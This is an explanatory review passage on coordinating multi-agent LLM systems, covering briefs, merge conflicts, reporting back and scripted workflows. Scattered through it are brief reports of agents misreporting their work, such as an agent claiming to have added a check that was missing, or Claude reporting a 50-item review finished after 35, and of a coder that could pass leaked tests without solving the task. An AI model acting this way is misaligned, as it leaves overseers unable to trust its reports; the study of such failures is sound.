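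By then Devin could also act as a lead, splitting a large job among other copies of Devin. Yan reports two recurring faults in its briefs. The first is that leads told workers in too much detail how to do the job, which Yan attributes to training on small delegated tasks. This causes problems when the lead doesn't know the code well. For example, a lead that has never read the payment code might tell a worker to fix a rounding error in a specific function. If the error comes from somewhere else, a worker that follows the brief will change the wrong function, when it might have found the cause if it had been told only the symptom.

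The other fault is that leads assumed their workers shared their context. A worker told to use "the format we agreed on" can't tell which format is meant, because only the lead's context contains the agreement. Yan doesn't say how often either fault occurred, but reports that both took dedicated work to fix and that Cognition was still improving on them.

Leads can also add false information. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked for the release years of lists of titles without saying they were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The novel was not in the training data of GPT-5, the lead, which asked its worker for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The worker answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the novel.

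When GPT-5 stated in a brief what kind of work a title was, it was right at least 76% of the time for books from 2014 to 2019, and at most 6% of the time for books from 2026. When it searched without a worker and added the kind of work to its search, it was right 63% of the time for the 2026 books. A single agent can also recover more easily from a bad guess, because it sees both the guess and the search results. In one case, the lead asked a worker for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The 2026 novel of that name appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913 and the lead accepted it.

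A rule against leads adding anything to the user's request would also remove useful additions. For example, one lead added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which made it easier for the worker to find the right book. It might work better for the lead to quote the user's words in the brief and label everything else as a guess, but Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this. Magentic-One's lead similarly separates facts from guesses in its ledger.

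### How well models write briefs

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give each worker only what it needs. It used 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. In one scenario, a theorist and a coder work on an optimisation problem, each with a reviewer, while a dispatcher alternates between the two sides. The coder needs the background to the problem, the rules for its code and its write-up, its order of work and an instruction to report back. The dispatcher needs only the rule for taking turns. Every scenario also includes a distractor, a fragment such as advice on naming tags, which may help the lead write prompts but is of no use to any worker.

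Each model did two versions of the task. In one, it listed the fragments each role needed. In the other, it wrote the briefs, and a program checked them for phrases distinctive of each fragment. A model passed a scenario only if every role got exactly the right fragments. The 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of scenarios on average.

| Model | Listing fragments | Writing briefs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
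| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.8% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Skill at related work evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, scored below average, as did Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained specifically to delegate. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63% at medium effort and 53% at both low and high.

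The briefs were better than these pass rates suggest. When listing fragments, Opus 4.8 gave the roles 95% of what they needed but passed only 18% of the time, because one extra fragment is enough to fail. Some extra fragments also matter more than others. In the same task, Claude Fable 5 handed out about 0.4 unneeded fragments per scenario, nearly all of them the distractor. GPT-5.5 handed out about 0.5, nearly all of them information meant for another role. This second kind of mistake can do real damage. For example, a coder that receives the private tests meant for its reviewer could write code that passes them without solving the problem.

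Leads often left out background that several roles needed. In the optimisation scenario, for example, a code reviewer that isn't told what the problem is can't judge whether the code solves it. Depending on the team design, 27 of the models left out this shared background for 17% to 45% of the reviewers that needed it, and for 12% to 39% of the agents whose work they reviewed. One likely reason is that shared background doesn't look like part of any one worker's job.

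Models also confused which role owned which document. In one design, a planner and its critic work on PLAN.md, and a coder and its reviewer work on SOLUTION.md. The handover instructions for the two files share most of their wording, and models sent each set to at least one wrong role in roughly a quarter of cases. A planner that receives the instructions for SOLUTION.md may overwrite the coder's work.

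A stranger mistake was to put the instruction to open a document inside that same document. If the line "read problem.md before you start" appears only in problem.md, a worker won't see it until after opening the file. Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They did not run workers on the briefs, so their results don't show how many of these errors would have spoiled the work.

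### Repairing a brief

Suppose a purchasing manager at a carmaker asks whether chips could run short again as they did in 2021. The lead divides the question among three workers, who will look into the causes of that shortage, the state of supply today and what carmakers have changed since. The first worker could receive Anthropic's original brief, "research the semiconductor shortage", or something like this:

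> Find out what caused the 2021 shortage of chips for cars. The user buys parts for a carmaker and wants to know whether it could happen again. Two other workers are covering current chip supply and what carmakers have changed since the shortage, so leave those out. The user thinks a factory fire was the main cause, but nobody has checked this. Prefer company reports and government inquiries, and use news articles mainly to find them. Return up to five causes in order of importance, each with a short explanation, a source and its date. If good sources disagree, include both views. Stop after about 15 tool calls, or earlier if new sources only repeat what you have. List anything you could not establish.

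The year and the industry rule out the misreading that sent Anthropic's workers in different directions. The worker can't see what the other two are doing, so it needs to be told. Otherwise it would have good reason to look into today's supply. The user's purpose is the kind of shared background that models often leave out in PerspectiveGap. It helps the worker decide what deserves space, since dependence on a handful of factories could cause another shortage more easily than a single accident.

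In the sentence about the fire, the lead reports the user's belief without stating it as fact. If the lead had written "explain how a factory fire caused the shortage", the worker might have answered that question correctly and still misled the user, as happened with the song.

The advice on sources steers the worker away from pages that merely rank well. The fixed format makes the three reports easier to combine, and the dates let the lead spot outdated sources. The lead won't see the worker's searches, so it can learn about disagreements and gaps only if the worker reports them. Fifteen calls is the top of Anthropic's range for a worker on a direct comparison.

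The brief suggests no search terms, because the lead hasn't searched yet and knows no better than the worker which ones will succeed. It also leaves out the rest of the conversation. At roughly 200 tokens, it is already tiny compared with a full trace, so the lead has little reason to shorten it.

Even a careful brief can't include what the lead hasn't learned yet. If the worker studying the 2021 shortage finds that its main cause still exists, the worker studying today's supply should be told immediately, but in a system like the original Research, that second worker won't get the finding while it is working.

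## Duplicated and conflicting work among parallel workers

Workers that can't see what the others are doing may repeat each other's work or produce parts that don't fit together. This causes more trouble when they are writing than when they are reading. When two of Anthropic's early research workers both looked into supply chains in 2025, the user paid for much the same search twice, but neither report damaged the other. If two workers write the same part of a program in different ways, the program contains both versions, and later code may rely on either. Someone then has to notice the conflict, choose one version and fix any code that used the other.

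This is a large part of why most systems with several agents still only let their workers read, as Yan observed in April 2026.

### Merge conflicts

Programmers had this problem long before they had agents, and most handle it with version-control software such as Git. Each programmer works on a separate copy of the code and saves changes as commits. Git then merges the copies by comparing each with the version they both started from. It keeps both programmers' changes if they are in different parts of a file, but if both changed the same lines, Git can't determine which version to keep, so it stops and reports a merge conflict. For example, two editors of a travel guide would cause a conflict if one corrected a hotel's phone number and the other deleted the hotel's entry.

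*AgenticFlict* (2026) examined merge conflicts in changes that AI coding agents proposed on GitHub. Most of the conflicts were small, but a few were very large. Conflict rates varied considerably between agents.

Merge conflicts are at least visible, but some changes merge cleanly and still break the program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One worker speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price it has looked up, and changes the existing update function to discard the copy when a price changes. Another worker adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't discard the copies. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. If the new function then lowers a copied price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100.

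Xia and colleagues looked for such failures in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Agents wrote the two changes in each pair separately, and only one of 834 runs failed because of the combination. But Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted the original changes, and had probably removed most clashes. When the researchers deliberately altered a function that the agent's code had to call, 105 of 108 runs failed after merging. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 89 of the 108. Everyday parallel work presumably falls somewhere between these extremes, but the study doesn't show where.

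### Cursor's SQLite experiment

Conflicts were a serious problem in the planner-worker system that Cursor had used to build a browser. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared that system with a redesigned one. Each had to write SQLite, a database program, from scratch in the programming language Rust.

Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual but not the source code, the tests, the finished program or internet access. It graded the results on sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of database queries and their correct answers, and never told the agents that the suite existed. After each run, people read the code and the record of the run to check whether the agents had cheated or neglected anything the tests don't cover.

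Both systems had the same models and the same amount of time, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the browser project's successive designs. In two of the four model mixes, a single model, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, did everything. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the mix, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four of the new system's runs eventually reached 100%.

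The difference was largest with Grok 4.5. The new system reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before it had run for two hours.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
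| Packages | 54 | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, and conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor stopped the run. Its 54 packages, each roughly one major component, included three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. The new run settled on nine packages early and never added another.

Lin considers most of the 68,000 commits busywork, and the table supports this. Commits also fell almost as steeply as conflicts, so much of the improvement came from making far fewer changes. The figures are weaker evidence on whether each change had become safer.

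The old system also wrote much more code. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8, the old system wrote 19,013 lines and scored 97%, while the new one wrote 4,645 lines and scored 100%.

Cursor sells the product it was testing, and Lin describes only one run of each system per mix. Cursor also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it because its runs went out of control and Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts. So the redesign doesn't work equally well with every strong model.

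### Five failures and Cursor's remedies

Lin considers duplicated design the old system's biggest coordination failure. Two planners with no information about each other would build the same thing in different ways, as with the three SQL packages. Cursor addressed this with prompts alone, which now tell a planner to make design decisions itself instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no question is decided in more than one of the parts it hands out. For example, if it assigns storage to one worker and queries to another, it should first decide how both will represent a row of a table.

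Even planners that knew about each other could disagree and keep undoing each other's edits to the same files. Merging software can't settle a disagreement about design, so agents record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the relevant document, and the compiler checks these references. When two documents contradict each other, a reconciler merges them, and the references show which code has to follow the merged version. This remedy combines prompting with software, and the reconciler is probably another agent, though Lin doesn't say.

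Workers also overwrote one another's work. To resolve a merge conflict properly, a worker has to stop its own task and understand another worker's. Workers were bad at this and tended either to wipe out the other change or to abandon their own. Cursor added a separate agent, which wrote neither change, to resolve the conflict on behalf of both sides.

Some files had far more conflicts than others because they had grown too large. Many agents had each added a little code, and none was responsible for the size of the file. Workers can now flag such a file, and software then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

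Agents tended to avoid changing core code even when it needed changing, which Lin attributes to their experience with codebases where people supervise the work. Prompts now allow an agent to make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits an error finds the comment and updates its own part, so the agent that made the change doesn't have to know which agents' work depends on it.

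Cursor made other changes at the same time. It replaced Git with its own version-control software, which has handled peaks of 1,000 commits per second, and gave the agents a shared folder of notes that every new agent reads first. It also had several kinds of reviewer check the work. Lin doesn't report any runs with just one of the remedies removed, so their separate effects are unknown. The prompts against duplicated design would be the easiest for another developer to copy, but it's unclear from this experiment whether they would have been enough alone.

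### Cognition's rule of one writer

Cognition avoids most of these conflicts by letting only one agent make changes, a rule Yan set out in April 2026. Other agents can give it advice. Some of them are reviewers. Another, which Yan calls a "smart friend", is a stronger model that the writing agent consults when it gets stuck, or automatically for tricky jobs such as merge conflicts.

Yan found that the writer should ask the adviser broad questions, such as what to do next, because it may not have identified the real difficulty. The adviser also needs some training in how to respond. If the writer has never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again, but models tend to make up a theory instead.

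The arrangement depends on the weaker model detecting when it needs help. Cognition's SWE-1.5 didn't do this well enough when paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairing strong models worked better, and the choice between them depended mostly on which was best at the task, such as debugging or writing tests.

Yan was also sceptical of large demonstrations such as Cursor's browser, because they have a simple test of success that most real software lacks. The same objection applies to the later SQLite experiment. Although the agents never saw the test suite, they had an 835-page manual that described in detail what the program should do. A company adding a feature to its own product rarely has such a detailed specification.

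Parallel writing has since been used on real software. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days. The job suited parallel writing because a rewrite can be compared against the old program, which isn't possible for a new feature.

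Cognition doesn't apply its rule to every job either. When a lead Devin splits up a large task, such as a migration that touches a dozen services, the rule seems to apply only within each part. Yan does reject networks of agents that negotiate with one another without a lead.

### Whether agents can settle conflicts by message

Controlled studies give some support to Yan's doubts about negotiation. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program and could message the other at any time. The researchers had written solutions containing all the features, so every task could be solved, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflicted.

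Agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell as the number of agents grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. Another agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it had no access to the other agent's copy.

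Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones have similar trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of requests that two developers might make without knowing about each other. In 50 of the pairs, the requests call for conflicting changes to the same code, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while the other wants an option to sort it in descending order.

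A single agent given both requests succeeded in 62% of these pairs. Two agents working simultaneously without knowing about each other succeeded in 16%. Telling them about each other raised the success rate to 26%, though that increase could be due to chance, and with the best way of exchanging messages it reached 32%. On 35 pairs where the two parts only had to fit together, the drop was smaller, from 86% with one agent to 57% with two unaware agents.

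The agents mostly discussed the right things, but too late. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before they started editing. Using better software to merge their work afterwards made little difference. On the clashing requests, the unaware agents succeeded 14% of the time with Git alone and 16% with the addition of a model trained to resolve conflicts.

Taking turns worked much better, at 54%, because the second agent could build on the first one's finished code, though it sometimes overwrote that code instead. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30% of handovers. Agents that saw who had made an edit often compared it with their own request and replaced it, treating it as a failed attempt.

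The version most relevant to hierarchies had one agent receive both requests, give each to a worker and write no code itself. It succeeded in 58% of the clashing pairs, only two fewer than the single agent. A lead that knows about both requests can warn the workers before they start, whereas the separate agents had to discover the problem themselves. With weaker open-weight models, using a lead lowered the success rate more, to an average of 46% compared with 60% for a single agent.

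The best evidence against Yan's view comes from *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes a flat team of agents at Microsoft. Each agent announces which part it will do, settles overlaps by direct message, works on its own copy and merges the result. The harness also delivers every new announcement or finding to the other agents the next time they use one of its coordination tools, so they don't have to remember to check. This avoids at least some of the late reading that Mediratta and colleagues found.

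Zhan and colleagues gave agents six hours to rebuild existing programs. On the five hardest tasks, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of these, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, and further to 55.1% with 1,024. Rebuilding these programs involves far more separate work than two requests to change the same lines, so agents can more easily avoid interfering with each other. The experiment varied the number of agents, so it doesn't show whether a lead with as many workers would have done better.

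### Conflicts that remain under a lead

A lead's instructions to keep to separate files don't always stop workers from conflicting. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested a lead with several workers, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, the workers shared one copy of the code, and the lead warned them not to interfere with each other. In the other, each worker had its own copy, and the lead merged the finished changes. If a merge failed, the worker whose change had caused the conflict had to fix it. Cursor gives that job to a neutral agent.

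On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, workers with separate copies scored 63.3%, workers sharing one copy scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. The hierarchy therefore beat the single agent only when its workers had separate copies. Warnings were more useful on Commit0-Lite, where agents fill in Python libraries whose files and tests already show which parts depend on which. There, the single agent scored 53.1%, workers sharing one copy scored 56.1%, and workers with separate copies scored 59.1%. Going from four workers to eight lowered the score, which Geng and Neubig attribute partly to workers changing closely related code.

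In some commercial products, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the lead and its workers all edit the same set of files. For *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks with workers switched on, and read the full traces of all 1,062 runs. They counted 804 coordination failures, and 213 of them (26.5%) involved agents writing at the same time. An agent overwrote a deliverable in 120 cases, and agents collided in the same file in 42.

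Giving every file to exactly one worker also risks leaving a necessary part unassigned. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Kimi Code assigned five workers to parts such as the parsers, the documentation and the examples, but none to the core module, and the finished package passed none of its tests.

Work can also go undone where two assigned parts meet. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a worker. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided that access. A single agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them depended on this access.

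A lead can also break its workers' code by editing the parts they share. While rebuilding a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, the lead added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, even though every line that imports another file contains one. The lead then ran 27 tests, but all used single-line programs, so none revealed the mistake.

Single agents make this kind of mistake too. Lyu and colleagues attributed 15 of the 27 breakages they could explain in long single-agent runs to edits to shared code, and 15 of 22 in hierarchies. But hierarchies broke their code more often and lost more tests when they did. Two of the 30 long hierarchy runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

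## How results return to the lead

A worker reads far more than it can pass on to the lead. If a lead starts 20 workers, and each reads 100,000 tokens and returns a 2,000-token report, together they read two million tokens, ten times what a 200,000-token context window can hold. The lead receives only 40,000 tokens. Anthropic describes search as compression, and in this example the workers compress what they read by a factor of fifty.

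The lead then has to write its answer from the remaining 2%. Most of the other 98% is menus, repetition and irrelevant pages, which the lead doesn't need. But each worker has to choose what to keep without knowing what the other 19 have found.

### What a report leaves out

Workers' results can easily reach the lead without any sign of how reliable they are. If one worker takes a director's name from a company's latest annual report and another takes one from an undated web page, the two names may look equally reliable to the lead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* examines two trained methods for combining workers' results. Both rely on model-written summaries, which the review describes as "lossy and uncalibrated". The review found no method that tracks how certain each worker's claim is.

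Asking each worker for a probability doesn't always help. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. These estimates don't help the lead determine whether the connectors match, but it could tell if the agents reported the types instead.

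Chu and Shen measure this loss as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

Here $U$ is everything the agents have seen, $P^*$ is the set of probabilities they would report if they calculated perfectly, and $R^*$ is the lowest average error achievable from each. For the connectors, the loss is one bit, which is all the information in the answer. For several sensors that watch the same machine and err independently, the loss is zero, because a formula can combine their probabilities exactly. So conclusions are enough when each worker has separate evidence about the same question, but not when the answer depends on how the workers' facts fit together. In a test with 60 orders and products, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

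Workers' reports also tend to omit failed attempts, because workers mostly write up what they found. If a report says only that a director's name was "not found", the next worker may repeat the same five searches. A failed attempt can also contain a clue that the worker didn't recognise. To measure how much this matters, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules for *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. A single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history, while in aaseparate chain, eight agents played once each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The notes had enough room for all the rules, but after eight games the chain had only reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

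Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Liu let the writers read the full record of every earlier game but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates the benefit, but across all 56 games the change still recovered about 60% for Sol. When a rule took several games to work out, the early players didn't understand what they had seen and left it out of their notes, so later players had nothing to compare with their own observations.

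A tree of planners also produces summaries of summaries, since each planner bases its own report on its workers' reports. A tree may well lose less information than Liu's line of agents, because a planner reads several reports side by side. But a planner cannot combine observations that its workers left out.

Finally, a worker may leave out something that matters only to another worker. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents ran experiments to improve the training of a small language model without seeing each other's results. Within their first two experiments, five of the six had found the same improvement, which was to halve the amount of text the model processed at each step. The duplicates used roughly a third of the budget.

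### Fuller reports, files and messages

In Cursor's browser project, workers' final reports covered their results as well as concerns, unexpected findings, feedback and any departures from the task. According to Lin, this let information travel up the tree to planners with a wider view, without workers having to talk to each other.

A worker can only report a concern it has noticed, however. Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to mark which rules it had verified and to record anything it couldn't explain, but this didn't improve scores in these games. With notes of up to 1,500 characters, the next players scored 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.83 when the writers received no such instruction. Raising the limit for ordinary notes from 300 to 1,500 characters did help, increasing the score from 1.65 to 3.83.

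Longer reports fill the lead's context window, which the workers were supposed to prevent. To avoid this, Anthropic has workers save their full output in files. A worker on the board question could save a table of directors with sources and dates, then send the lead a two-line summary and the file's location. The lead opens the table only if it needs to, for example when two workers disagree, and a later agent can read the table instead of relying on the lead's retelling. Anthropic recommends this especially for code, reports and charts. Saving the full output also fits Liu's advice to keep the raw record outside the context window and give it to whoever writes the next summary.

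Requesting one detail can work better than receiving everything. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of 1,024 entries and the other needed one of them. When Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and needed eight times the reasoning allowance to get all 25. When it requested the entry first, it got all 25 with a much shorter message.

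Files help only if agents open them at the right time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared a log of their attempts while improving libexpat, a library for reading XML files. One submitted a new check, and two minutes later the other submitted its own version of the same check. The second agent had read the log only at the start of its session. They later duplicated work again, even though one had written down what it was about to do.

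Workers could instead send each other messages, but Yan found that they don't do so by default. Yan attributes this to the models' lack of training on tasks that required such messages. In Devin, a worker can write to its lead, which passes the message on to the workers it concerns. In April 2026, Cognition was still working on how a worker should raise a discovery that ought to change the others' work. This is hard partly because the worker has to know what the others are doing, which is another reason to mention it in the brief.

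Too many messages can also cause problems, as when some of Anthropic's early agents distracted each other with constant updates. Sending everything through the lead limits these distractions but slows the spread of good ideas. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of ten with a lead to flat teams that shared findings on a forum. On the three tasks tested, the teams with a lead did worse at every budget than both the flat teams and agents working alone. On one task, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. The paper attributes this to the lead, because workers had to wait for it and could share findings only through it.

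These tasks scored every attempt, so agents could immediately see whether a colleague's idea was worth copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) likewise found communication most useful when agents could check discoveries objectively. A false finding could spread just as fast on a research question with no such check.

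### Waiting for every worker or acting on each report

A lead can wait until all its workers have finished, as the lead in Research did in 2025, or deal with each report as it arrives. A lead that waits can't continue until its slowest worker finishes, as in Cursor's early rounds. By the formula in *Orchestra-o1* (2026), running workers in parallel and waiting for all of them is still faster than doing the same tasks one after another, unless coordination takes longer than the combined running time of every worker except the slowest.

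If each of ten workers has a 10% chance of stalling, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A stalled worker delays about 65% of rounds, or 88% with 20 workers. If a worker normally takes five minutes but takes 30 when it stalls, the average worker takes 7.5 minutes, while the average round takes about 21 at the 65% rate.

Cursor's planners avoid this by handling each report when it comes in. In 2025, Anthropic expected its own system to benefit from doing the same, but warned that this would make it harder to coordinate results, keep the agents' information consistent and stop errors from spreading.

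*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consistency problem with a program under repair. One worker reports that the tests pass, and another then reports that it has tidied up the code. The first report was true when it was written, but it no longer shows that the program works. Nothing in either report indicates this, so the lead has to infer that it should run the tests again. Messages can also arrive out of order. In a shopping task, an old offer arrives after the lead has already saved a better agreement for $42, and the lead should ignore the offer because it predates the agreement.

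Zeng and colleagues ran 200 such tasks with nine models, which succeeded 26.0% of the time when reports arrived one by one and 29.7% when they arrived together. The gap was small, but all nine models did worse with one-by-one delivery, and eight used more tokens. The models had the most trouble with repeated reports and failed workers, both of which require the lead to leave most of its finished work unchanged. In one scheduling task, the lead gave its final answer while a worker still held a plan the lead needed, and the system shut that worker down before it could deliver the plan.

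Telling the lead to rebuild its plan after every report raised the score for handling reports by only about three points out of 100 in the three models tested, and none scored above 43. The harness held some reports back to create awkward moments, so the study doesn't show how common such moments are or how much time delivering reports separately would save.

Some systems compromise between the two. In *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025), the lead starts a worker and keeps reasoning, pausing only when it needs that worker's answer. The lead in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* merges each worker's changes as they come back, then has the computer check the combined project. That check would catch a report that another worker's changes had made out of date, at least when the result is code or a formal proof.

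### Dynamic workflows

In late May 2026, Anthropic added a feature to Claude Code that keeps most workers' reports out of the lead's context window. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Claude writes a script that can start tens to hundreds of workers. The harness runs the script in the background and stores each worker's result in a variable, and Claude receives only what the script returns at the end. Developers used such workflows to rewrite Bun.

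For the question about board members, a script might look like this in simplified form:

```
companies = agent("List the IT companies in the S&P 500.")
boards = empty table

repeat up to 3 times:
    missing = companies with no entry in boards
    if missing is empty, stop repeating
    for each company in missing, in parallel:
        boards[company] = agent("Find the current directors of "
                                + company + ". Give sources and dates.")

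return boards and any companies still missing
```

Each call to `agent` starts one worker. The text in quotation marks is its brief, and the script fills in the company's name. If a worker fails, its company stays on the missing list and the script tries again, so no model has to keep track of which companies are left. But the script can't check whether an answer is correct, so it counts a wrong list of directors as finished.

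Joining lists takes no judgement, so the script can do it. If the user wanted an essay on how these boards differ, a final worker would have to read all the reports, and the problem of compression would move to that worker. This last step has to wait for all the other workers, as Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) points out, so a slow worker delays the result even when a script does the joining.

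Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* sets out the limits:

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Workers running at once | 16 by default, adjustable up to 256 |
| Workers in one run | 1,000 |
| Items in one parallel step | 4,096 |
| User input during a run | Only answers to permission requests |
| The script's own access to files and commands | None, so workers have to do this |

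Most runs should stay well below these numbers, since Claude aims for fewer than ten workers by default. The harness restarts a stalled worker up to five times. Each new attempt gets the original brief but no record of earlier attempts, although any files the worker already changed stay changed. If all of a worker's attempts fail in a parallel step, the script receives an empty result and continues. Anthropic's sample script, which looks for missing login checks in a website's code, drops empty results. A user could therefore get a clean report without learning that one of the files went unchecked, which is why the example above returns the missing companies.

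### Code or a model in charge

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a model should never run a loop that ordinary code could run. Their example is a request to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line loop avoids the mistakes a model may make when it chooses every step, such as fetching the first page twice, forgetting the fifth or stopping early.

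The argument is that small risks add up. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ decisions right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per decision, it gets 100 decisions right only 37% of the time. A better model, at 99.9%, would manage 90%, but a loop in code will repeat a step 100 times on every run. The formula underestimates the success rate if the model can detect a skipped page and go back for it. Still, there is little reason to accept the risk when the loop is so easy to write. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its workflows. In a security review of 50 items, Claude might deal with 35 and report that it has finished.

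Running the loop in code also keeps the context small. When a model runs the loop, every result stays in its window so it can choose the next step. In Qi and colleagues' design, the window's contents depend on how deeply tasks are nested, not on how many steps came before.

Their agent for operating a computer, built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of the OSWorld test within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. What ran the loop may not explain the whole gap, because the two agents presumably differed in other ways too.

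Some evidence points the other way. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of guiding Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a conversation that had to follow a flowchart. In one, the model saw the entire flowchart. In the other, software tracked the current step and showed the model only the instructions for that step. The software version produced fragmented reasoning and took wrong turns. But the model still had to choose the branch at each fork, with less information, so the comparison is a poor test of loops that need no judgement.

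In a dynamic workflow, a model also has to write the script, and any mistake in the script recurs each time it runs. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B write a workflow for every question in six sets. Without special training, the model was less accurate on five of the sets than when it answered directly. The exception was a set that called for web searches, which only the workflows could make. After training on good examples, the model scored 88% overall, up from 76%. For the last stage of training, the researchers discarded scripts with faults such as leaving out context a worker needed, or telling a reviewer which answer to expect.

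A fixed script also can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee. Suppose several workers on the board question discover that the list of companies is out of date and that two of them have merged. A lead that read the reports could correct the list immediately. The script above would search three times for the board of a company that no longer exists, because it has no code to check for such a discovery, even if one of its variables contains it.

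The user can stop the run, edit the script and start it again, but this may repeat finished work. Claude Code reuses saved results only up to the first worker that failed or whose brief has changed. If a script started four workers and the second failed, the third and fourth run again even if they had finished.

Splitting the job into several shorter workflows restores some flexibility. Anthropic recommends this for users who want to approve each stage, and the lead in *DynaFlow* can read the results of one workflow before writing the next. The more often it changes its plan this way, though, the more of the workers' reports end up in its context window. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better choice for open-ended research, where nobody can write the steps in advance.

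## Drifting subgoals and misjudged stopping

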